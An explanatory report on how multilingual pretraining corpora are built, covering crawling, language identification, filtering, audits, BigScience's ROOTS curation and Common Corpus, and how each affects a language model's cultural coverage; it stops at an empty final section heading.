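# Curated, community-sourced multilingual pretraining corpora and cultural coverage in language models

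## What is a pretraining corpus, and why might it leave cultures out?

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text from which a language model first learns. For most models, the bulk of that text comes from the public web, where software collects it page by page. Some projects instead work language by language, draw on many kinds of sources, and rely on speakers of each language to propose, supply, describe or check the texts. The people who build these curated, community-sourced corpora hope that the resulting models will know more of the world's cultural variation and respect it. To judge whether that hope is justified, readers need to know how a model learns from text, what researchers mean by "culture", and what automated collection misses.

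### Learning from text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output) so that the actual next token would have received a slightly higher probability. Training therefore lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. This process doesn't require people to write lessons or mark answers. A model trained to continue thousands of Finnish pages about saunas learns facts about saunas as well as Finnish grammar, because both help it predict the next token.

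How much a model learns about a custom therefore depends heavily on how often the custom appears in the corpus. A wedding custom described on one page in a billion barely changes the model's parameters, and a custom that nobody wrote down has no effect on them.

A freshly pretrained model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers fix this through post-training, in which they train the model further on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning), judgements about which of two answers is better (preference training), and problems that need long worked solutions (reasoning training). These datasets are much smaller than the pretraining corpus, but they strongly influence the finished model's default behaviour. According to *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), they also contain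 much less about culture than web text does.

The web text comes from crawlers, programs that start from a list of addresses, called seeds, download those pages, and follow their links to further pages. Most builders of open corpora take their pages from the free archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007. The archive holds over 300 billion pages.

Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* puts English at nearly half of all web addresses. *www state of multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts it at only 20% of web pages, just ahead of Chinese at 19%, with Spanish at 7.7%. For model builders, the mix of languages in the Common Crawl archive matters more than the mix on the web at large. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) found that about 40% of the documents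 they extracted from the archive passed their test for English. Common Crawl also describes English as overrepresented in its data.

### The argument for community sourcing

Community-sourced corpora are meant to draw on varied local sources and so include local content. A model trained on them should then learn local knowledge and produce culturally varied outputs, but any of these four steps can fail.

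Contributors may submit newspapers and Wikipedia articles that the crawl already included. Cleaning software may remove their texts, or the texts may survive but amount to a few million tokens among trillions. A fact may appear too rarely for the model to learn it, or the model may have already learned it from English pages. A model can also learn a fact without using it. For example, a model that answers every quiz question about Tamil food may still suggest pasta to someone who asks for a dinner idea without naming a country.

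A curated corpus usually adds text in a language that previously had little. If the model then improves, the gain may come from the extra text rather than from how it was chosen.

### What researchers mean by culture

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) observes that language-technology researchers seldom define culture and instead use region, language or topics such as food and etiquette as proxies for it. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and identified four senses in which the benchmarks treat culture in practice. In the table below, the examples for preference, dynamics and bias are texts that Sahu and colleagues sorted with this scheme.

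| Culture as | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Facts, traditions and symbols that a person can recall | A question about which dish belongs to which holiday |
| Preference | Shared moral, social or political attitudes, usually taken from surveys | A British user's remark that they still cannot accept the 2016 referendum result |
| Dynamics | What people do in a particular situation, through talk, stories and emotion | A shy traveller's question about how to approach people in the United States |
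| Bias | Stereotypes that a model's output repeats | A story about two people at a courthouse, followed by the question of which one abstains from drugs |

The courthouse story gives no clue to the answer, so a model that confidently picks one of the two names is drawing on a stereotype.

The boundaries between these senses are unclear. When Sahu and colleagues had three people label the same texts, agreement on the cultural category ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scheme still separates things that people easily confuse, above all knowledge and preference. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that most prominent benchmarks test one of those two and treat culture as a set of fixed facts or survey answers. Anthropologists would object to both approaches, since they study culture as something people argue over and change.

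Besides knowledge and values, a model's choices can also go wrong in the last link. *DiSCo* (2026) tests which option a model picks from several equally sensible everyday options, each rooted in a different culture, when nothing in the prompt points to a culture. With |C| cultures on offer, an even-handed model would pick each one's option 1/|C| of the time, and a model could fail this test even with a perfect score on facts.

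None of the four senses corresponds to a language. Spanish is the main language of some twenty countries with different foods, schools, histories and politics. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) counts 658 billion tokens of Spanish in its web corpus under a single label. A model could train on all of it and learn a lot about Spain and Mexico but little about Honduras, because the text does not mention countries evenly. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise one benchmark, LLM-GLOBE, for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture", which overlooks Arabic speakers in the diaspora. The label also fits Morocco badly. People may write about their culture in more than one language, as Nigerians and Indians do when they write about their own lives in English, which they do a great deal. The size of an Arabic or Spanish corpus therefore does not show whose culture it covers.

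### What never reaches the crawl

A lot of culture is spoken, and a lot of what people print never goes online, so cleaning text collected from the web cannot recover it. AlKhamissi and colleagues warn that the platforms researchers draw on, such as Reddit, X and Wikipedia, mostly reflect Western, male, urban and digitally literate users and leave out rural, indigenous and offline views.

Africa is the starkest case. Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), from a laboratory at the University of Pretoria, reports that 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl are in an African language, fewer than six in ten thousand, on a continent with more than 2,000 languages. The archive recognises only 28 of those languages, so the figure probably misses some African text that is there under other names. But better labels would not close a gap of that size. When the laboratory pooled the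 best open African text it could find, from the crawl and elsewhere, it ended up with 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. HPLT 3.0 has 73 billion tokens of Finnish alone. (The two teams may count tokens differently, so the comparison is rough.)

The crawler misses other online pages because it finds pages by following links, and a village newspaper or a poetry forum in a small language may have few links pointing to it. Common Crawl has responded by asking speakers of languages other than English for addresses to add to its seeds, though it still doesn't crawl sites that opt out. Vaughan, an engineer there, counted 266 contributions from 67 people at one point, which had added more than 4,700 addresses. A similar campaign for African languages followed.

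### Language identification

After the pages are collected, a program called a language identifier sorts them by language, since there are billions of pages and nobody could sort them by hand. Most language identifiers are small programs that compare short sequences of letters with patterns from text whose language is known. Since August 2018, Common Crawl has used one called CLD2, which has labels for 160 languages.

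Penedo and colleagues explain that a page in a language outside a language identifier's list is either dropped or labeled as another language. Pages in listed languages can be mislabeled too. Data Science for Social Impact gives the example of a Hausa page labeled Arabic, which no one looking for Hausa will find. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) reports French hotel ratings labeled as Maltese, a Chinese reference labeled as Hebrew, and a French blogger's greeting in alternating capitals that an identifier labeled as no language.

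Small languages face a further problem, because even an accurate language identifier can fill their corpora mostly with pages in other languages. GlotLID, one of the best identifiers, has an average false positive rate of about 0.01%, so for a typical language, it wrongly applies that language's label to about one in ten thousand pages from elsewhere. The January 2026 crawl contains 2.30 billion pages, according to Purdue RCAC, a university computing centre, which would mean about 230,000 mislabelled pages. If the crawl has 20,000 pages that really are in the language, and the identifier finds every one, 92% of the resulting corpus is still wrong. Real errors cluster more than this, mostly between related languages, but Penedo and colleagues did find small-language corpora in which false positives made up over 90% of the data.

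Until recently, it was hard to tell how well language identifiers work on real web text, because the usual test sets consist of clean professional translations or Bible verses. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) built a test set from web pages. More than eighty volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers who speak the languages concerned, marked which lines of a page were in their language. Many did this at online hackathons. The test set has 373,230 lines in 109 languages and dialects, 78 of which have at least 100 lines.

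The identifiers are scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the lines labeled as a language are really in it with how many of that language's lines get the label. GlotLID scores 94.2 on a popular test of clean translations but only 60.4 on CommonLID, which is still the best result of the eight identifiers when every language counts equally. CLD2 scores 79.3 on the languages it covers, compared with GlotLID's 68.6 on a longer list, but drops to 49.5 over the full set because it scores zero on every language it has no label for.

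Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also tried general-purpose language models, the best of which was OpenAI's GPT-5, on a sample pooled from several test sets.

| Languages | GlotLID (F1) | GPT-5 (F1) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,351 languages | 90.0 | 70.3 | 19.7 |
| African languages | 90.6 | 66.6 | 24.0 |
| 76 widely supported languages | 93.5 | 91.8 | 1.7 |

The 24-point result on CommonLID holds for African languages in the pooled sample, though people sometimes quote it as a general result. It also probably makes GlotLID look better than it is, because the Bible is the only available text for many rare languages, so the same text is used to train and test the identifier. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

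CommonLID's builders acknowledge that they could only show volunteers pages that existing language identifiers or datasets had already picked out. The test therefore omits pages that all of these missed, and some people at the hackathons ran short of text to label. Better tools cannot settle every case, because speakers themselves disagree about where a language ends. Of the 2,043 lines that received two different labels from volunteers, 1,218 were labeled as two kinds of Arabic.

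### Filters

After sorting the pages, builders remove those that look like spam, menus or gibberish, using simple rules about the average length of words, the share of lines that end in punctuation, and how often words repeat. They based many of these rules on English text. Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones and German words have more, so a word-length limit that suits English removes good pages in both languages. Thai has no spaces between words, so builders need a separate program to find the words before they can apply rules about them.

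One common rule requires a page to contain at least two "stop words", very frequent words such as "the". Each language needs its own list. Penedo and colleagues generated lists automatically, mostly from Wikipedia, but the lists for some languages included many English words because the Wikipedias in those languages contained so much English.

People who know a language could set the limits, as native speakers did in 13 languages for an earlier corpus, ROOTS. In *CulturaX*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) judged this too expensive to extend to 167 languages, and noticed that some of the limits chosen by hand from small samples removed hardly anything. So they used software that cuts the worst-scoring 10% of pages for each measure and language. One measure is how poorly a small model trained on that language's Wikipedia predicts a page's text. This filters out a lot of rubbish, but presumably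 also dialogue, dialect and song lyrics, which do not read like an encyclopedia and are where one would expect to find culture.

### Audits, old and new

For years, hardly anyone checked the text in web-crawled corpora. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language corpora in five widely used web datasets. Fifteen of the samples contained no correct sentences, and in 87, less than half of the text was usable. Much of the "Shona" in one dataset was Kinyarwanda, a related language from another part of Africa, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, an unrelated language from Ghana.

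Averages weighted by the amount of text in each language hid these problems. In mC4, the dataset with the Shona and Hawaiian text, 92.7% of sentences were correct by that measure, but 72.4% were correct when all languages counted equally. Eight large European languages supplied over 63% of the dataset, and almost all of their text was correct. Filtering afterwards with a stronger language identifier improved quality but also removed good text. In one dataset, it raised the correct share of the Lingala text from 8% to 80% but discarded half of the correct sentences. Kreutzer and colleagues worried about "representation washing", where a long list of languages gives an impression of progress that the contents do not support.

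Corpus builders have since fixed many of these problems. HPLT 3.0, from a European academic consortium, has about 30 trillion tokens in close to 200 combinations of language and script, and 45% of the tokens are in languages other than English. The previous version removed near-duplicates only within each crawl. For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues removed them across the whole collection for all but the three largest languages, and the share of unique text segments rose from 52% to 73% on average. Native or fluent speakers then read samples in 23 languages. In most of these languages, no more than a few percent of pages were in the wrong language. The exceptions were Bosnian, where 66–75% of pages were in another language, mostly Serbian, and Asturian, where 19–31% were, usually Spanish. Obvious machine translation and other unnatural text are harder to measure. One Czech reader flagged 34%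 of pages and another flagged 1%.

That is much better than the 2021 results, but the two audits do not cover the same languages. The worst results in the older audit were for African languages, and of the 23 languages in the newer one, only Yoruba is African.

FineWeb2, from the company Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL, is broader, covering 1,868 combinations of language and script from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Its builders addressed several of the failures above. They switched to GlotLID, which recognizes more languages. They replaced the single confidence cut-off used in earlier corpora with one for each language, set a standard deviation below the median confidence score and kept between 0.3 and 0.9. To test ways of adapting the English filters, they trained 207 small models on the filtered text. In about a third of the languages, more than a tenth of the pages contained none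 of the words typical of that language, and they dropped most of those pages.

The remaining text can still be scarce and come from only a few kinds of sites. In 70% of the 1,868 corpora, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, and only 203 corpora have at least 10,000 documents. Because the Bible is a translated text, a model can learn a language's grammar from it but almost nothing about how the people who speak that language live.

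Middle-sized languages have problems of their own. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had a language-model agent search FineWeb2's 26.5 million Slovak documents for systematic faults. A native speaker then judged samples without knowing where each came from. The largest fault was a farm of machine-generated pages, which made up 5.32% of the documents and 12.3% of the words overall, and 38.7% of the documents in one 2023 crawl. Some pages were in Czech, and FineWeb2's remedy for mix-ups between related languages had never applied to Slovak, which fell below the 10% threshold. The agent also reported a network of machine-translated sites as a fault, but the speaker disagreed, finding 7% of those pages defective compared with 8% of pages picked at random.

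FineWeb2's tests suggest that local expertise may improve a corpus. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on FineWeb2 and on its rivals in 14 languages, and FineWeb2 beat earlier multilingual corpora in 11. In some languages, however, it lost to a corpus whose cleaning rules someone, often a native speaker, had designed for that language alone. Within each language the models trained on the same number of tokens, so longer training cannot explain the difference. The tests covered reading, general knowledge, language understanding and common sense, but not culture.

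## How is a corpus curated language by language?

FineWeb2's losses suggest that, in a single language, cleaning rules designed by a native speaker can beat automatic ones. Working that way in dozens of languages at once takes an organisation. The best-documented attempt is BigScience, an international research collaboration that ran from early 2021 to mid-2022 and produced the ROOTS corpus and the BLOOM model. ROOTS holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and came out in July 2022.

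Both are now outdated. ROOTS has about 341 billion tokens, around half as many as HPLT 3.0 has in Spanish alone. But its builders documented each step in unusual detail, including what went badly.

The BigScience project began with a public grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes the project as a reaction to a "train first, ask questions later" approach, in which companies took web text because it was convenient. The project planned to have people choose the sources and to use programs only to clean the chosen text. It built about 62% of the corpus this way.

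### Choosing the languages

*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the list of languages grew in three steps. The organisers started with eight of the world's most spoken languages and looked for fluent people to work on them. Language communities then advised them to expand Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, which includes most languages of sub-Saharan Africa, and Hindi and Urdu to a larger group of Indian languages. Finally, any three people fluent in another language could add it if they committed to selecting its sources and guiding its cleaning. The organisers set that condition to avoid the failures that auditors had found in corpora sorted by language identifiers alone, such as text labelled Shona that was really Kinyarwanda.

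The project ended up with 13 language groups: Arabic, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, English, French, Indic languages, Indonesian, Niger-Congo languages, Portuguese, Spanish, Vietnamese, and programming languages, which count as one group. The selection depended more on who volunteered than on how many people speak each language. It includes Basque but not German, Japanese or Russian. German was the most common language after English among the 24 participants who answered a survey at the end of the project, but apparently no group of three participants took it on.

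### Finding the sources

Volunteers built the BigScience Catalogue by describing where to find text before collecting any. They filled in an online form, in English, for each newspaper, book collection, website, existing dataset or language organisation they could think of. Each entry has fields for the languages, the region, and who holds the text and on what terms, which the project needed for its data governance.

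McMillan-Major, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Language Data Sources*, tested the form on the French newspaper *Le Monde* and then ran six online hackathons between October and December 2021, each lasting one to six hours. For three hackathons, they worked with existing networks of researchers: Masakhane for African languages, Machine Learning Tokyo for Asian languages, and LatinX in AI for Latin American Spanish. The others covered Basque, English in the Americas and Europe, and English in the Indo-Pacific. The organisers split English by region because they wanted text from the different places where people use a language.

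Forty-one people, fewer than the organisers had hoped for, submitted entries describing 192 sources. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports a later total of 252, with at least 21 for each language category. Eleven of the 41 answered a survey. Six had added sources only in languages they knew well, but three had added sources in nearly all the target languages, most of which they didn't know. Calling the catalogue "community-sourced" is therefore slightly generous, though the survey is too small to show by how much.

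Of the first 192 entries, 98 were original sources such as newspapers or websites, 64 were datasets that other researchers had already prepared, and 30 were organisations that might have text to share. The texts added to ROOTS include Catalan parliamentary sessions, Vietnamese poems, Arabic song lyrics, and children's books in Xhosa and Zulu.

Volunteers struggled with some questions, especially how much text a source contained. *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the catalogue, suggested breaking the task into smaller parts and having some volunteers review entries. The missing sizes mattered because the organisers knew how many sources each language had well before they knew how much text those sources contained.

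### Retrieving chosen websites from an existing crawl

The team used a separate method for websites. Participants had proposed 456 sites, mainly to widen the geographical spread of the English, Spanish and Chinese text, and another 192 came from homepages in the catalogue. After removing duplicates, the team had 614 domains.

The team looked these sites up in Common Crawl's index, which lists the position of every page in the archive, and downloaded only their pages from 18 snapshots made in 2020 and 2021. BigScience called this method "pseudo-crawling". It lets a small team collect the websites it wants without running a crawler.

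Of the 614 domains, 48 were not in the index. Another 27 had no ordinary web pages (the team skipped PDFs and other formats), which left 539 with usable text. Programs then removed menus, along with pages that were very repetitive, had few stop words, or got a low confidence score from the language identifier. Finally, the team dropped every domain with less than 2 MB of remaining text, leaving 147 datasets.

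With this method, people with local knowledge can change what goes into a corpus from the archive, but they cannot add a site that the crawler never visited. The 2 MB minimum was also hard to meet for small languages. ROOTS has less than 2 MB in total for each of 11 African languages.

The sites that survived supplied much of the text in languages where text was scarce. Five sites supplied 46% of the Swahili in ROOTS, and a single site supplied 23% of the Kinyarwanda. Spanish had 108 sites, far more than any other language, but they supplied only 17% of its text.

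### Cleaning one dataset at a time

Newspaper sites and dictionaries contain different kinds of unwanted text, so the team wrote a collection of small functions and chose a sequence of them for each dataset. Some functions work on one document at a time, such as one that deletes lines containing computer code. Others work across the whole dataset. For example, a line of at least 15 characters that appears ten or more times is probably a menu or an advertisement, and finding such lines requires counting them across all the pages. For newspaper sites, the team lowered the threshold to two appearances. One function only removes notices from the English Wiktionary, such as requests that readers add a pronunciation.

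A visual tool showed what each function did to sample documents and how much of the dataset it removed. Participants, including native speakers, used it to adjust the sequence of functions and try again. In one case, the first sequence left only 7 MB of data. The samples showed that the function that removed repeated lines was deleting the articles themselves. The site had reorganised its addresses between crawls, so the archive held the same article at several addresses, and the function removed every line as if it were part of a menu. The team added a first step that dropped these copies, and 134 MB remained.

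An automatic pipeline could easily have kept the 7 MB dataset, because a small dataset doesn't look wrong until someone reads it and notices what is missing. Finding this fault took attention more than fluency, since anyone can see that whole articles have disappeared. Some of the benefit credited to native speakers in a project like this may come from having anyone check the data.

The team also dealt with overlap between datasets. It had both raw and processed versions of OpenITI, a collection of historical Arabic texts, and chose to keep the processed one. It discarded Wikipedia pages from the retrieved websites because it had Wikipedia from another source. After cleaning, 485 datasets still contained text.

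### Why 38% still came from a crawl

The other 38% of the corpus came from OSCAR, a ready-made corpus drawn from Common Crawl's February 2021 snapshot. Laurençon and colleagues say they included it partly to make BLOOM comparable with earlier large models, which had relied heavily on Common Crawl. They also needed more text. Research on scaling had tied a model's performance to the amount of text it trains on, and the chosen sources fell about a third short of the amount suited to the team's computing time.

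ROOTS contains more crawled text than OSCAR's 38% share suggests. About 11% of the corpus is program code, so OSCAR supplied about 43% of the text in human languages. Several of the chosen sources were also web corpora, including WuDao, which supplied a significant part of the Chinese text.

OSCAR text went into ROOTS in only 13 languages, the ones for which native speakers had set the filters: Arabic, Basque, Bengali, Catalan, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish, Urdu and Vietnamese. No Niger-Congo language is among them. The rule protected small languages from badly filtered text, and it also meant that the largest single addition to the corpus went entirely to other languages. (They probably did not lose much, given how little African text the crawl contains.)

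One of the filters catches repetitive pages. A program splits a page into overlapping runs of n characters and counts how often each run occurs. If there are N different runs, it takes the k most frequent, where k = ⌊√N⌋, the square root of N rounded down. Then it computes

repetition ratio = (occurrences of the k most frequent runs) / (occurrences of all runs).

For example, with n = 3, the text "ok_ok_good_ok" has 11 runs of three characters. Nine of them are different, so k is the square root of nine, or 3. The runs "ok_" and "_ok" occur twice each and every other run occurs once, so the three most frequent runs give a ratio of (2 + 2 + 1)/11 = 5/11. The square root is meant to treat short and long pages alike, because counting only the most frequent run penalises short pages and counting every repeated run penalises long ones.

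A program does the counting, but native speakers used another visual tool to choose n and the ratio above which a page counts as spam. They also reviewed the list of stop words for each language, because spam written for search engines contains few stop words.

Speakers also edited the lists of words used to flag pornographic spam. Their instructions were to keep only words that people always use in a sexual context, and to remove insults, medical terms, and any word for race or sexual orientation. These limits were meant to avoid a problem that Le Scao and colleagues mention in an earlier corpus, whose block list had also removed LGBTQ+ text and African American English. In ROOTS, the spam filter removed about 1% of the documents in each language.

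ROOTS also had a Wikipedia-based filter like CulturaX's, but speakers set loose limits for it so that the corpus would not contain too much encyclopedia-style prose.

Together, the filters removed 5.2% of the Basque documents and 48.8% of the Bengali ones. The other 11 languages lost between 10% and 26%. The Bengali pages may have been worse, or the person judging them stricter. The list of contributions credits one person with helping to set the limits for Basque, one for Bengali and two for Chinese, so one person's judgment could have had a large effect.

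Deduplication did not require someone who spoke the language. The team first used SimHash, which gives similar documents similar short fingerprints. It marked about 0.7% of documents as near-copies but wrongly matched long documents. For documents longer than 6,000 characters, the team instead searched for long identical passages and found that about 22% of the data was duplicated.

### Many sources, little text

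Laurençon and colleagues divide the corpus by the part of the world that each language comes from. The languages of Eurasia have 1,321.89 GB, Indonesian has 18 GB, and the languages of Africa have 0.4 GB. (A gigabyte here is 2³⁰ bytes.) The African share of the natural-language text is therefore

0.4 / (1,321.89 + 18 + 0.4) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

Together, 22 of the 46 languages make up about one byte in 3,300 of the corpus. Swahili and Yoruba account for three-quarters of that share. Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170,360 bytes, about the length of a short novel.

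Yet the Niger-Congo category easily reached the minimum number of sources. The table compares McMillan-Major and colleagues' count of catalogue entries at the end of the hackathons with the text that ended up in ROOTS.

| Language group | Catalogue entries | Of which organisations | Text in ROOTS (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 60 | 18 | 451.7 |
| Spanish | 36 | 17 | 163.1 |
| Niger-Congo | 29 | 13 | 0.4 |
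| Vietnamese | 29 | 6 | 40.7 |
| Basque | 23 | 8 | 2.2 |
| Catalan | 21 | 6 | 16.6 |
| Chinese | 20 | 7 | 243.8 |

The Niger-Congo languages had more entries than Chinese but only about a six-hundredth as much text. Each entry counts once regardless of size, so WuDao counts the same as a small collection of children's books. Nearly half of the Niger-Congo entries were also organisations that may hold text, rather than texts themselves. Catalan had a relatively large amount of text from few entries because researchers had already built large Catalan corpora that BigScience could add.

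Meeting a target for variety of sources does not guarantee enough text, and twenty-nine sources cannot make up for having almost none. Volume alone is not enough either, because the text may come from too few kinds of source, as in FineWeb2's many corpora of Bible and Wikipedia pages.

The 0.03% covers text in African languages, not all writing from Africa. Arabic counts as Eurasian, even when the text comes from Egypt or Morocco. Counting all of the roughly 70 GB of Arabic as African would raise the share to around 5%. Text from the six English and four French sources from Africa in the catalogue also counts as Eurasian. Bytes are a rough measure too, since a Hindi letter takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, but correcting for this would not close so large a gap.

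The Pretoria laboratory's later pool of African text, at 18.6 billion tokens, is probably around a hundred times larger than the African part of ROOTS. Some of that text may have gone online after 2021, but the comparison suggests that a longer search would have found much more.

### What needed a speaker, and what it cost

Local people were the best source of websites that people in their region read. Fluent readers had to check the word lists and judge whether borderline pages were real writing. Choosing the order of the cleaning functions mostly required someone willing to read samples. Programs handled the other tasks, such as looking up domains, extracting text, counting repetitions, finding duplicates, and blanking out phone numbers and email addresses in the OSCAR text.

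Software also helped people find likely errors. The team trained a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, on the whole corpus and measured how many tokens per byte it produced for each dataset. Unfamiliar text splits into more tokens, so the team inspected datasets with unusually high ratios. Some had the wrong language label, while others were harmless, such as old books with rows of asterisks between pages.

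The effort is easier to measure in people than in hours. More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues identified 365 of them as direct contributors to its released work. These figures cover the whole project, including the model, so the corpus accounts for only part of the effort. Most participants were volunteers. BigScience had no legal entity of its own, which made it quick to join but left it with no money to pay contributors or buy licences. Hugging Face lent two programme managers, one full-time and one part-time, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have got as far without such help.

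Time was just as tight. The last hackathon was in December 2021, and training began in March 2022, on a date that depended on the supercomputer. The team had to do much of the work of setting rules for handling data, finding sources and cleaning them at the same time, though ideally it would have done these in order.

Akiki and colleagues accept that a much smaller group could have trained a multilingual model on a filtered copy of OSCAR. They justify the larger effort on grounds of responsibility and inclusion, and don't claim it was the most efficient way to build a good model. Finding out whether BLOOM learned more about local cultures as a result requires testing the model itself.

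### After ROOTS

BigScience held its closing workshop in May 2022. Two follow-up projects continued its work, BigCode on program code and BigLAM on material from libraries, archives and museums. The ROOTS cleaning tools, however, were last changed in March 2023, less than a year after their release, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

Later corpus builders kept many of the measurements but stopped involving speakers of the languages. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, modelled the Wikipedia-based filter in CulturaX on the one in ROOTS. Penedo and colleagues went further with FineWeb2, subtitled "One Pipeline to Scale Them All". Hugging Face led FineWeb2 and had earlier coordinated BigScience. Thomas Wolf helped start BigScience and is an author of FineWeb2.

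The change makes sense because the older method would need thousands of volunteers, even with only one or two for each of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script. Many of them would find only a few hundred pages to judge.

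## What can other sources add to a web crawl, and how much weight do they get?

Builders have to go to libraries, ministries, broadcasters and local publishers for text that the crawl never reached. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens that the Paris company Pleias built without a general web crawl. All of it is out of copyright or openly licensed.

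| Collection | Contents | Tokens (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Culture | Old books and newspapers | 886 |
| Open Government | Laws, court cases, patents, financial filings | 407 |
| Open Code | Computer programs | 283 |
| Open Science | Papers and theses | 281 |
| Open Web | Wikipedia, Wikisource, video transcripts, question-and-answer forums | 73 |
| Open Semantic | Facts from the Wikidata database, written out as short sentences | 68 |

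Little of this text also appears in a web crawl. Langlais and colleagues looked at the top 1,000 sites in FineWeb, the English predecessor of FineWeb2, and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped.

Adding sources doesn't necessarily add text from new regions, though. English makes up nearly half of the collection, with 969 billion tokens, followed by French with 275 billion and German with 112 billion. Hindi has 0.46 billion and Basque 0.35 billion. The collection has 78 times as much Latin as Hindi, and no language of sub-Saharan Africa is among its 50 largest.

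### Old books and newspapers

Newspapers record much of what a test of cultural knowledge might cover, such as festivals, weddings, food prices, sport and local quarrels. Novels add dialogue and private life. Most recent books and newspapers are still in copyright, so an open collection has to rely on old ones. Pleias took its books and newspapers mainly from libraries in Europe and the United States. They are mostly in 13 European languages, with small amounts in others such as Arabic, Bengali and Urdu. English and French make up more than three-quarters of the text.

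The American newspapers run from 1690 to 1963 and the German ones from 1794 to 1957. For Spanish books and most of the smaller languages, Pleias kept only titles from before 1884, whose copyright has almost certainly expired.

The Polish books and newspapers therefore stop more than thirty years before Poland regained its independence. They make up nearly half of the Polish text in Common Corpus, and much of the rest is probably EU documents and Wikipedia. A model trained only on the Polish in this collection would get nineteenth-century prose and administrative text, such as rules for public tenders, but very little writing by modern Poles about their own lives.

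The writers were also a narrow group, so people who could not read, or who lived under colonial rule, appear in this text mostly as others described them. Pleias filtered the text with a classifier it trained to find passages that are violent or demean people by race, sex, religion or disability. This makes the text safer to train on, but presumably also removes some evidence of what people believed at the time.

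Old text seems to change what a model learns. Langlais and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on Common Corpus and tested it on MultiBLiMP, which measures how often a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Guessing scores 50%. The model scored 99.7% on Middle French, compared with 84.7% for Google's similarly sized Gemma 3 model, and 92.5% on Latin, compared with Gemma's 73.0%. On Hindi it scored lower than Gemma, 91.6% to 96.6%. It also did worse at choosing sensible endings for everyday stories, averaging 52.6% to Gemma's 59.4%, where guessing again scores 50%. The two models differ in more than their training text, so these gaps are only suggestive. Langlais and colleagues expect old literature to make a model's writing less generic, but they tested neither this nor cultural knowledge.

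### From page images to text

Libraries often hold old print as page images. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the images into text but makes many mistakes on worn paper and old typefaces.

Pleias estimates how damaged a text is with CLD2, the language identifier that Common Crawl uses. CLD2 recognises the language of a long passage even if it contains many errors, but it often fails on a short, damaged one. Pleias runs it on every stretch of seven words and counts how often the result differs from the language of the whole document. In one passage from the *Mercure Français* of January 1793, the result differed for 41% of the stretches, which gives a quality score of 59%. The French national library had estimated that 85% of the words in the document were correct.

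Another Pleias model then corrects the errors. It usually leaves correct words unchanged, but it can rewrite the text on badly damaged pages, so some prose that appears to be from the eighteenth century may have been generated by the model.

Text can remain unusable even after correction. In *Dynaword*, Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues (2025) report that they considered the Danish part of Common Corpus, then about 0.3 billion tokens, for their own Danish collection but rejected it because most of the text was unreadable.

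### Official documents and encyclopedias

Governments publish a lot of recent text, much of it already digital. American patent documents make up about half of Common Corpus's Open Government collection, but government text also helps some small languages. Common Corpus has 3.6 billion tokens of Maltese, almost as many as of Swedish and nearly eight times as many as of Hindi, most likely because the EU publishes its laws in Maltese. Much of that text is translated, and it is about regulations. A model can learn from it how institutions work and how officials write, but hardly anything about everyday life in Malta.

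Encyclopedias cover local history, places and well-known people in a neutral style, and volunteers keep them up to date. They contain little of the everyday knowledge that local people share but don't think worth an article. They also depend on having enough volunteers. *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (2026) used 91,410 sentences of Wikipedia text for Uyghur, which has around ten million speakers, and 22,680 for Manx.

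A large document count can also be misleading. Common Corpus has 6.1 million documents in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, but they average fewer than 100 words each. Most are probably from the Cebuano Wikipedia, where a computer program wrote nearly all the articles.

The vocabulary study also compared Wikipedia with crawled text by continuing to pretrain models on one or the other in Maltese, Manx and Uyghur. The models trained on Wikipedia were better at recognising names of people and places, which makes sense because an encyclopedia is full of names. Those trained on crawled text were better at labelling parts of speech. The two corpora probably also differed in size, though the study found no clear link between corpus size and results.

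### Speech and local websites

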